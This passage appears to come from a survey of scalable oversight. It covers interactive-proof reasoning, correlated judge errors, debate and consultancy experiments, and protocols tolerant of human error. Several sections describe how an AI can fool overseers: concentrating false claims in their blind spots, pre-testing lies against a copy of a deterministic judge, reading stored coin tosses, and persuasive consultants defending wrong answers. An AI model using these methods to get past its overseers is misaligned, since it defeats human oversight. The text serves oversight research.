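Repeating an interactive proof reduces the error because the verifier tosses fresh coins each time. An overseer's mistakes may not be fresh. Suppose there is one type of flaw that she can't see, and a share b of the false claims she reviews have only that type. She accepts all of these. Suppose also that each run of her test catches any other false claim half the time, and that she accepts a claim only if it passes all k runs. Her overall rate of false acceptance is then

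b + (1 − b)/2^k.

With b = 5%, this gives:

| Runs | No blind spot | 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0001% |

After ten runs, almost all the remaining errors come from the blind spot, and further runs can't reduce the error rate below 5%. The overseer always accepts a false claim inside the blind spot. Since soundness has to hold for each claim separately, her test isn't sound, even though she catches almost 95% of false claims.

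The 5% also holds only for a fixed mixture of false claims. If an AI learns which flaws she misses, it can limit its false claims to ones with those flaws, and b rises to 100%. The AI doesn't need to intend this, because training that rewards accepted answers will favour any flaw she overlooks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research, predicting that optimization will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

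### Overseers who make the same mistakes

Adding overseers helps only if they miss different things. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

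Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula gives k votes if the judges err independently (ρ = 0) and one vote if they always err together (ρ = 1). Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

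The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the pairs came from those people disagreed on most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes can overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

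Asking one model again is unlikely to do better. Hossain and colleagues trained a small model twice, changing only the random seed, and the two versions shared more errors than different models typically did. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, although a majority vote of the three strongest models alone was still more accurate.

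### Assuming that errors are rare

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, UK AISI, May 2025) proposes a way to account for systematic errors in debate. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones.

In this protocol, Bob, the debater attacking the claim, can overrule some human answers. He chooses in advance a rule for which answers to replace, and the rule can cover at most a fraction ε of the questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of replacements.

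This protects the judge from rare errors, but it also defeats many sound arguments. Suppose Alice argues that a lawyer would approve all 1,000 passages of a contract, and ε is 1% of those passages. Bob may replace ten of the lawyer's approvals, and he needs to replace only one to defeat her. A reader of the post similarly worried that all the answers relevant to a question might fit inside the fraction Bob can overrule.

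Another difficulty is deciding which questions the 1% refers to. A lawyer might misjudge only 1% of clauses in ordinary contracts but most of the clauses an AI designs to mislead her. Hilton and Irving distinguish the questions people normally receive from those trained debaters put to them, and warn that accuracy on the first kind doesn't establish safety on the second.

The size of ε is hard to determine when nobody has the right answers. One commenter in the discussion suggested a partial check, in which larger teams of experts get more time to answer some of the questions. The commenter also suggested raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, but that would base ε on convenience rather than on how often people are wrong. The protocol also needs an opponent to exploit the possible errors, and an overseer with a single AI doesn't have one.

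### Blind tests and questions the AI can predict

Some checks demand very little of the overseer. Suppose a factory has two machines that sound identical to its manager, and an AI claims that it can tell them apart by sound. She can test this without hearing any difference herself:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose a machine and records ten seconds of its sound.
2. She plays the recording to the AI and asks which machine it came from.
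3. She compares the answer with her coin toss.

This is the graph protocol with machines in place of graphs, and it uses no algebra. If nothing in the recordings distinguishes the machines, the AI's chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row is again about one in a million. Her part is so simple that the AI has little opportunity to confuse her.

But passing the test shows only that the recordings differ in some way the AI can detect. If one machine stands near a road, the AI may be recognizing traffic. If the AI also says that one machine has a worn bearing, she needs another test for that claim.

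The test fails if the AI can guess her choices. People who try to choose at random tend to switch between options too often. If she changes machines 80% of the time, an AI that hears no difference can start with a guess and then always name the machine it didn't name last time. It gets all 20 answers right with probability 1/2 × 0.8¹⁹, or about one in 140. If she always alternates, its chance is one in two. If it can read the file where her computer stores the coin tosses, it passes every time.

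Predictability also matters when the test involves no secret shuffle. An auditor who always examines the 20 largest payments will never find a fraud among the small ones. A language model that always gives the same output for the same input is especially predictable as an overseer, because an AI with a copy of it can test lies in advance until it finds one that the overseer's questions don't expose. This is a practical version of Arora and Barak's result that a verifier without randomness can achieve no more by asking questions than by checking a written proof.

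Of the two ways the fourth premise can fail, predictability is easier to fix. The auditor can number the payments and roll dice to choose one, provided she writes the list before the AI can influence it and the AI can't alter the payments after seeing her choice. But choosing randomly doesn't help if she misreads the payment.

### A protocol that allows for human error

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc keep the human as the verifier but let her make mistakes. The claim and any records it refers to stay fixed during the review. The AI gives an initial answer, and then each round has three steps:

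1. The overseer chooses something to check and asks the AI for the details.
2. The AI replies.
3. She carries out the check, then accepts the claim, rejects it or starts another round.

The overseer rejects if even one check fails, or if she runs out of rounds before she has enough evidence. She can ask questions just to understand the answer, but these use up rounds and don't count as evidence.

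Anyone who applies the protocol must supply two numbers for each check that counts:

- q, the false-pass bound, is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when she carries it out correctly.
- c, the execution bound, is the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly.

Both must hold however the AI behaves and whatever has happened so far. A false claim is certain to fail only if the check would expose it and she carries the check out correctly, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The probability that it passes is therefore at most

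q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This formula assumes the worst case, in which every check she gets wrong passes. If q is 1/2 and c is 0.9, then q̄ is 0.55.

She keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and a failed check sets it to 0. To keep the probability of accepting a false claim below δ, she accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20. With q̄ = 0.55, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.82, so the score is 19.9 after five passes and she accepts after the sixth, when it reaches 36.

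Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that if the claim is false, the score reaches the threshold with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the AI uses. For a false claim, the score is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to 0, so on average it never rises. The same is true of the money held by a gambler who never gets better than fair odds. If she starts with £1, she has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding £20, because a higher chance would make her average holdings exceed £1.

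The guarantee doesn't require the rounds to be independent, so the overseer can follow up on earlier answers and the AI can adapt to her questions. But the theorem doesn't remove the blind spot described earlier, because it requires c to hold for every false claim and after every possible conversation, even one in which she has already made mistakes without noticing. If she can never see a certain type of flaw, then c is 0 for claims with that flaw, q̄ is 1, and passing a check adds nothing to the score. An overseer who gets 95% of checks right on average can't set c to 0.95 because, as the paper points out, a success rate averaged over people or tasks is no evidence for a bound that has to hold in every case.

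The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If the AI can revise a rejected answer and resubmit it, each new false answer is another chance for the overseer to make a mistake. If each false answer independently has a 5% chance of being accepted, the probability that the overseer would accept at least one of 20 is 64%.

### Why more checks can make a review worse

A true claim has to pass every round, but an honest AI may still give an inadequate reply, and the overseer may reject by mistake. Let a be the lowest probability that an honest AI's reply is true, checkable and sufficient. If the overseer needs K passed checks to reach the threshold, has at least K rounds, and a and c are the same in each round, she accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)^K. If a and c vary, the bound is the product of all their values.

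The effect is large even when both parties are fairly reliable. With a = 0.99, c = 0.9 and six rounds, the bound is only 50%. If the overseer raises c to 0.99, she needs only five rounds and the bound rises to 90%. These are minimum values, because some mistakes do no harm. She might misread a time and still correctly conclude that two sessions don't overlap.

More checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but increase the risk of rejecting a true one, so a review can be too short or too long. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give an example with q = 0.2 and an honest AI that always replies adequately. The overseer carries out the first check correctly with probability 0.985, and this falls by 0.001 each round as she tires. If she wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, the review can last anywhere from two to 11 rounds. If her checks are less reliable,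 there may be no length that meets both limits.

The overseer also has limited time, so adding checks leaves less time for each one. Splitting a large check into smaller ones is worthwhile only if the smaller ones are so much easier that they make up for the shorter time spent on each.

### A conference schedule

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc apply the protocol to the conference schedule described earlier. With ten sessions, the organizer has 100 requirements to draw from. Each session has one availability check, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions has one check for a clash of speakers and another for a clash of rooms.

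Suppose Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organizer draws the requirement about Lee's two sessions, she can compare the times with her own records, so the AI can't hide the conflict if she reads them correctly. But if this is the only conflict, she draws that requirement with probability 1/100. In general, with J requirements, one random draw exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/J, so q is 1 − 1/J.

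If she carries out each check correctly with probability at least 0.9, then q̄ is 1 − 0.9/100, or 0.991. She needs 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less than a third of the work and, if she made no mistakes, would settle the claim. The 332 checks are also useless for accepting true claims, because the probability that she makes no mistakes could be as low as 0.9³³², which is less than one in 10¹⁵.

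She might prefer to follow her suspicions, for example by looking first at speakers with several sessions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc allow this if she keeps a fixed probability of asking a random question instead, and the AI can't tell which kind it is answering. The guarantee then counts only the random questions, since a clever AI might have arranged to pass all the others. If only one question in five is random, the number of checks that must pass rises from 332 to 1,663. Following her suspicions may uncover conflicts much faster in practice, but nobody can say in advance how much faster.

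### Checking a matrix product

Freivalds' method does much better because a single wrong entry affects half of all possible checks. Suppose an AI is given the matrices

| A | | | B | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | | 1 | 5 |

The rows of their product are (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the AI claims that the last entry is 21. These are the results of comparing A(Br) with Cr, where C is the AI's answer, for the four possible columns r:

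| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | fail |

The error is in the second column of C, so it shows whenever the second number in r is 1. The same reasoning works for matrices of any size with any number of errors. If an entry in column k of C is wrong, we can group the possible choices of r into pairs that differ only in position k. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in the wrong entry's row, so the difference can't be zero for both choices in a pair, and at least one of them exposes the error. Hence q is 1/2, even if only one entry in a million is wrong.

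If the overseer makes no mistakes, a wrong product has a 3.1% chance of passing five of Freivalds' checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also work out a case with 20 × 20 matrices in which she sometimes makes mistakes. She can spend all her time multiplying the matrices herself or divide it among five checks. The targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong products and reject at most 10% of right ones.

| Method | Accepts a wrong product | Accepts a right product |
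|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | at most 6.2% | at least 93.8% |
| Five random checks | at most 3.3% | at least 91.1% |

Only the five random checks meet both targets. With four, the overseer would accept too many wrong products, and with six, they would reject too many right ones. This result is sensitive to the assumed figures for human reliability. If the full multiplication is half as mentally demanding as the example assumes, it also meets both targets, with a lower risk of rejecting a right product.

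### Which questions come with such bounds

An overseer can use the theorem to work out how much evidence her checks provide, but she has to find checks whose bounds she can justify. The value of q usually comes from the structure of the task. It comes from algebra in Freivalds' method, from a secret coin toss in a blind test, and from a complete list of requirements in the schedule example. For a formal proof checked in Lean, q is effectively 0.

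Sampling also gives a useful q when a few errors are tolerable. Suppose an AI claims that 10,000 invoices all match their delivery notes. If the company needs to know only that no more than 10% are wrong, each random check exposes an unacceptable set with probability greater than 1/10. A clerk who compares the documents correctly at least 99.9% of the time can keep the risk of accepting such a set below 5% by requiring 29 checks to pass. He accepts a fully correct set at least 97% of the time if he gets the right documents. The procedure gives no guarantee for sets in which a few invoices are wrong.

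Many important questions have no comparable structure. In the earlier example of a company that wants a loan, nobody can list every fact that might prevent repayment, so there is no complete list to sample at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc exclude questions without a definite answer, claims whose evidence is unavailable, and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. Their guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the records themselves.

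The execution bound c is harder to justify than q. Nobody has tested whether people can carry out the proposed checks reliably enough, and the paper's simulations use language models in place of people. Those models don't establish a bound either. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) states that the formal guarantees do not transfer when ordinary language models act as prover and verifier, because the verifier may miss a flaw or reject a correct argument.

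An overseer can raise c by simplifying the check or handing it to a tool. A short program can compare session times or multiply a matrix by a column without getting tired or being persuaded, so c is close to 1. This works because these checks need no human judgement. No such program exists for a lawyer deciding whether "reasonable efforts" is enough protection for her client, and nobody can say how often an AI could find wording that misleads her.

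## Experiments with a single AI consultant

In most experiments on consultancy, researchers give an AI consultant a question with one right and one wrong answer, and toss a coin to decide which answer it must defend. A judge who knows less than the consultant questions it for a few rounds and then picks an answer. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers compare the judge's accuracy with that of judges who watch a debate and, often, judges who get no help.

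*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the single-consultant design as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards answers that merely sound true.

### Judges who cannot read the story

Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories. The consultant could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the short passages that the consultant chose to quote, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as judges, consultants and debaters. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human consultant or debaters.

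Judges who questioned a human consultant were right 74% of the time in 96 sessions, compared with 84% in 154 debates between humans. With GPT-4 as the expert, accuracy was 80% in consultancy and 78% in debate, which is not a significant difference.

These averages combine two rates that are separate in an interactive proof: how often judges accept a right answer, corresponding to completeness, and how often they accept a wrong one, corresponding to soundness. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of right answers. When dishonest, GPT-4 fooled them only 13% of the time, but they accepted just 74% of its right answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so badly that judges could often tell it was lying, but were left in doubt when it was honest.

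With GPT-4 as the consultant, the average acceptance rates are within the usual limits for an interactive proof, which are at least 2/3 for true claims and at most 1/3 for false ones. When skilled human debaters took GPT-4's place, the rate of false acceptance tripled and rose above 1/3. Someone who had tested only GPT-4 might have wrongly concluded that the procedure was good enough.

In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Consultants revealed only 5.8% of the story on average. A judge can ask for a passage that would settle the question, but she doesn't know whether one exists, and the consultant can offer a different passage instead.

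The judges also gave probabilities. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who immediately answered 50% and stopped would have scored −1. Judges who questioned a human consultant averaged −1.24, so by this measure they would have done better to answer 50% without asking anything. Part of the shortfall comes from the penalty for extra rounds, but these judges were also often too confident.

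### Better consultants and worse judgements

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar story questions with language models as the experts. Their judges were 21 trained people, who gave 953 judgements in the final test, and several language models. The main results had GPT-4-Turbo as the expert:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
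|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Questioning one AI helped people considerably, even though it defended the wrong answer half the time. It helped the language model much less.

The researchers then made the consultants more persuasive. A model wrote several versions of each argument, and a second model, which had not read the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. This imitates training for approval, because the selection does not depend on whether the argument is right. With more versions to choose from, consultants became more convincing when defending wrong answers than when defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues think this is because the models had already learned to argue well for true answers, so selection could improve their arguments for false ones more.

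The same selection had the opposite effect in debate, where more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) cites a study by Arnesen and colleagues that trained the models instead of selecting among their arguments. That study also found that training made judges more accurate in debate but not in consultancy.

Asking the same language-model judge several times and taking the majority vote raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. One would expect this if a dishonest consultant's argument misleads the judge in the same way each time. Longer questioning may help more, since in Khan and colleagues' tests, consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive over as many as six rounds.

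A language model judge became less accurate in both consultancy and debate when the experts could argue but not show verified quotations. It was much more accurate when they could show quotations but not argue than when they could do both. A consultant can select a verified quotation but not alter it, whereas the surrounding argument helped the dishonest side more. This supports the rule in Zhang and colleagues' protocol that only passed checks count as evidence, however persuasive the conversation was. Zhang and colleagues also cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models made people work faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

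### Judges who see everything but understand less

In the story experiments, the consultant's advantage was that it had read something the judge had not. An overseer may also face an AI that reasons better than she does about the same material. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In six of the tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had all the information the consultant had. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the consultant, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

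Debate again gave more accurate judgements than consultancy on every task. But on most of the tasks where the judge had all the information, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On questions with images, consultancy was significantly worse than letting the judge answer alone. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore partly due to how misleading an assigned consultant can be, and Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as probably a weak baseline. They found no significant difference between one round and three.

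*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports the same pattern in an experiment on disputed factual claims. It compared human judges with language models, some of which had instructions to judge as a particular kind of person would. All five types of judge did better with debate than with consultancy. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o without such instructions 69.8%.

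The consultants in the 2023 and 2024 experiments are weak by current standards. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models, if they are also more persuasive, would mislead judges more often when defending wrong answers.

### Consultants that choose their own answer

A consultant that defends a wrong answer half the time is unlike a real assistant, which usually gives the answer it was trained to regard as right and, if capable, may be right on most questions. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it would have chosen itself. They did this by keeping only the runs in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. The model chose the right answer on 88% of questions about an article that only it could read, 84% of text questions without an article, and 71% of questions with images.

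The consultant was about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so the judges did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. Overall accuracy hides this problem, because a judge who believed everything would score 88% with a consultant that was right 88% of the time, while accepting every false answer. In the corresponding form of debate, an opponent argued against the answer the model had chosen. Judges then caught many more of its wrong answers, but also rejected more of its right ones. On questions about an article, judges were more accurate overall with the lone consultant, because it was so often right.

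The consultants were also harder to catch when they had chosen the wrong answer themselves than when the researchers had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a model tends to choose wrong answers on harder questions, whereas a coin toss also assigns them on easy ones. So the objection is right that the standard design exaggerates how often an overseer will hear a false claim, but the design may underestimate how often she will believe the false claims she does hear, since a deployed model's mistakes will be concentrated on questions she also finds difficult.

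Researchers have begun to study open consultancy with people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which participants faced open consultancy either by itself or with an added intervention. The paper also cites a critique, which includes a proposal to measure how strongly an oversight method rewards telling the truth over deceiving the judge, of using assigned consultancy as a benchmark.

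### Challenging answers to expert questions

Sedoc and colleagues tested a more structured kind of questioning with newer models. A language model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the argument, reject it, or challenge its weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The prover may change its answer when challenged. The researchers treat an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

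They used 198 graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test covering many academic subjects. Zhang and colleagues later divided the results according to whether the prover's first answer was right, which gives separate figures corresponding to completeness and soundness. "Accepted" here means accepted without any change of answer:

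| Test | Prover | Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
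| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On GPQA Diamond, the Claude and GPT verifiers accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. The Gemini prover gave too few wrong answers for a reliable estimate of how often its verifier accepted them.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no reason to trust an answer. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku could challenge claims it partly understood but accepted those it could not evaluate at all. If so, an overseer is most likely to approve an answer without objection when she understands it least. The stronger pair did better, but its verifier still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

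The exact rates are uncertain. Sedoc and colleagues report that Haiku accepted 77% of Sonnet's answers on GPQA Diamond and that 84% of the accepted answers were right. Drawing on the earlier project's records, Zhang and colleagues report 55% and 94% for the same pair.

It is also unclear how much the questioning adds. Sedoc and colleagues tried a simpler method, asking Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and trusting only unanimous answers. Sonnet gave the same answer all eight times on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right, about as good a result as the dialogue gave. The two methods caught different mistakes, though. Twelve of the unanimous answers were wrong, and the dialogue withheld approval from eight of them, but also from 27 that were right. Answers that both methods approved were right 96% of the time.

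All these runs rely on the prover to defend its real best answer. To test what happens when it does not, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA question and told it to argue for a wrong one. Haiku, which was not told about this, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. In a second test, the researchers also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and mentioned that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku then accepted 18, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

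Haiku accepted 6% and 9% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with 15% of the answers that Sonnet got wrong by itself. The last figure comes from only 47 answers, but the difference is in the same direction as in Kenton and colleagues' results. When a model is told to lie about every question, many of its lies are easy to catch because many of the questions are easy.

### What an average can show about soundness

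Across these tests, Haiku's false acceptance rate ranged from 6% to 32%, depending on the questions and on how the prover came to defend a wrong answer. Each figure is an average over a set of questions, whereas soundness depends on the highest rate any prover could achieve on any false claim.

If a verifier accepts 32% of wrong answers on average, it must accept at least one particular wrong answer with a probability of 32% or more, so the procedure misses any limit below 32%. But a low average doesn't show that the procedure meets a limit, because the verifier may still accept a few wrong answers every time.

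For example, Haiku accepted 18 of 198 wrong answers in the second stress test. Perhaps each wrong answer had about a 9% chance of being accepted, in which case repeating the review would help. Or perhaps Haiku would accept the same 18 every time and always reject the other 180. Each test ran each question only once, so the result is consistent with both possibilities.

A larger sample makes the average more precise but does not remove this difficulty. If a judge accepted none of 1,000 randomly chosen false claims, the judge's average acceptance rate for similar false claims from the same AI would probably be below 0.3%. That estimate would help someone who planned to ask the same AI similar questions, but it would not establish a limit for another AI, or for the same AI after more training.

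Averages can also hide differences between subjects. In the GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs on Humanity's Last Exam, 59% of accepted answers were right, compared with 31% of the rest. The gap was wider in mathematics (77% and 28%) but reversed in engineering (31% and 56%). There were only 25 engineering questions, so the reversal may be due to chance.

### Looking for claims that always fool the verifier

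Hammond and Adam-Day tried to measure something closer to the worst case. They trained provers and verifiers together and compared several protocols. In one, a single prover sends one message and the verifier decides. In another, which they call nip, the verifier can question a single prover over several rounds. They also tested debate and a protocol in which the verifier questions two provers that can't communicate with each other.

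Their first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each were isomorphic. Only nip improved on the verifier's own ability, and its verifiers learned to recognize isomorphic pairs almost perfectly. The verifier can succeed by picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for a similar point in the other, which is easier to provide if the graphs match. This strategy is impossible when the verifier can't ask questions, and harder to learn with two provers. Questioning one AI did better than debate on this problem, whose structure gives the verifier a good question to ask.

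The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its written specification. Half of the programs had a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Nip and the protocol with two isolated provers raised average accuracy the most, by about 11% over a verifier trained to work alone.

Hammond and Adam-Day then ran each test case ten times and counted the consistent failures, meaning cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most of the protocols had fewer consistent failures than the lone verifier, and the one with two isolated provers had the fewest. The researchers later changed the training so that the correct decision sometimes replaced the verifier's. This reduced consistent failures under every protocol, and debate did particularly well. It also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so part of the original 11% gain may have come from comparing the protocols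 with a poorly trained verifier.

Counting repeated failures separates bad luck from blind spots, which a single run per question can't do. But it finds only blind spots that appear in the test set and that the trained prover exploits. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that training could in principle find a valid interactive proof when a problem has one. The verifier would have to minimize its worst error over all possible inputs, against a prover that responds as effectively as it can to the verifier's strategy. In their experiments, they trained on a finite set of examples with simpler methods, and they warn that their results do not guarantee safety.

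## Assumptions that restore single-prover proofs: robust computations and low-degree oracles

None of the consultancy experiments could bound how often the most misleading consultant would succeed. Chen and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, prove such bounds for a single prover, even when the answer depends on an oracle such as human judgement. No protocol can do this efficiently for every computation and every oracle, so they assume either that the result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong, or that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial.

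### Robust computations

A Boolean circuit computes one output bit from a string of input bits, using gates for "and", "or" and "not". An oracle circuit also has oracle gates, each of which outputs the oracle's yes-or-no answer to a question. For a contract, the input is the text, each oracle gate outputs the lawyer's verdict on a passage, and the other gates combine her verdicts. The verifier has a description of the circuit but can consult the lawyer only a few times.

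Let ℓ be the number of oracle gates in the circuit. The circuit is ε-robust if, for every input, changing up to a fraction ε of the ℓ oracle answers leaves the output the same, even if a liar chooses which ones to change.

Suppose a contract counts as readable if the lawyer would find more than half of its 1,000 passages clear, and she would find 620 clear. An AI that claims the contract is unreadable has to misreport at least 120 of her verdicts, because 119 changes would still leave 501 clear passages. Each random check therefore has at least a 12% chance of finding a misreported verdict, so the probability that 37 checks find none is at most 0.88³⁷, or about 0.9%.

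However, if a single bad clause makes the contract unsafe, the AI needs only one lie, and the overseer is back to 990 checks for a 99% chance of finding it. If the contract had ten bad clauses, the AI would have to lie about all ten and about 370 checks would be enough, but the overseer doesn't know how many bad clauses there are.

Even the readability rule is not robust as it stands, because the definition covers every input. If a contract has 501 clear passages, one wrong answer is enough for the rule to classify it as unreadable. For the rule to tolerate 119 wrong answers, the problem must exclude every contract with between 382 and 619 clear passages, and the overseer can't tell whether a contract is in that range without estimating how many of its passages are clear.

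For a plain vote like this, she could do without the AI. If she asked the lawyer about 37 random passages and went by the majority, she would get the wrong result for this contract about 7% of the time. The AI's list of verdicts lowers the risk because a single mismatch exposes a lie. An AI is more useful when combining the verdicts takes a long calculation that the overseer can't do herself.

### Checking a record of the computation

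The protocols of Chen and colleagues share a basic plan:

1. The prover runs the computation and makes a record of every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. The prover proves that, given the recorded answers, the circuit asks the recorded questions and accepts.
3. The verifier picks some entries of the record, about 1/ε of them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

The second step involves no human judgement. The recorded answers replace the oracle gates, leaving an ordinary circuit, and single-prover proofs work for ordinary circuits.

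If the claim is false, every record that passes the second step has wrong answers in more than a fraction ε of its entries. Otherwise, changing a fraction ε or less of the answers could turn a rejection into an acceptance, and the circuit would not be robust. With 2/ε random checks, the verifier misses all the wrong answers with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%, and repeating the protocol reduces this probability.

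The prover must not be able to change the record after learning which entries the verifier will read. In the simplest version, the prover commits to the record by first sending a fingerprint of it, as in Kilian's construction, so the protocol is an argument.

The honest prover in this model can query the oracle any number of times. But if a real AI asked the lawyer about all 1,000 passages, the protocol would save her no work, so the AI has to predict most of her verdicts. An AI that predicts each one with 99% accuracy would pass all 37 checks only about 69% of the time. The overseer could allow a few mismatches, but she would then need more checks to get the same protection against lies.

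### Doing without cryptography

Chen and colleagues also give versions that are sound against every prover. These use a proof of proximity, which is an interactive proof about a long string where the verifier reads only a few of the string's positions. The verifier will probably reject a string that differs from every acceptable string in at least a fraction ε of its positions, but it may accept one that is closer to an acceptable string.

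Robustness makes this weaker guarantee sufficient. If the claim is false, the circuit rejects when it receives the lawyer's real verdicts, and it still rejects if someone changes up to a fraction ε of them. The true record is therefore far from every acceptable one, and the verifier will probably reject it.

A proof of proximity assumes that the verifier can reliably read any position it chooses. Here only the prover has the record, so the verifier has to ask the prover for each entry and then check it. The lawyer confirms that the answer is right, and the prover uses the doubly efficient proofs of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to show that the question is the one the circuit would ask. Without that proof, the prover could supply the lawyer's verdict on passage 5 when the verifier wanted her verdict on passage 312.

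### Why later questions need checksums

The check on the questions works if the questions depend only on the contract, but a review may have several stages. Suppose the lawyer first says which passages are unusual. The circuit then arranges those passages in pairs, and the next questions are whether the passages in each pair conflict. The passages in the 40th pair depend on her earlier answers, and the verifier has seen only a few of those.

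Under the definition of robustness, when someone changes an answer, the circuit recomputes the later questions, and only the changed answers count towards the fraction ε.

To check the second-stage questions, the verifier could require another proof of proximity, but this would show only that the questions follow from some list of first-stage answers close to the true list. Many lists are close to the true one, and they may lead to different questions. A cheating prover could wait to see which entries the verifier wanted and then choose the list that gave the most convenient questions. A proof of proximity is sound only for a fixed string, so it would not protect against a prover who changes the list during the protocol.

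Chen and colleagues therefore make the prover start by sending a checksum of each stage's record. The checksum is a summary designed so that any two different records close to the true one have different checksums.

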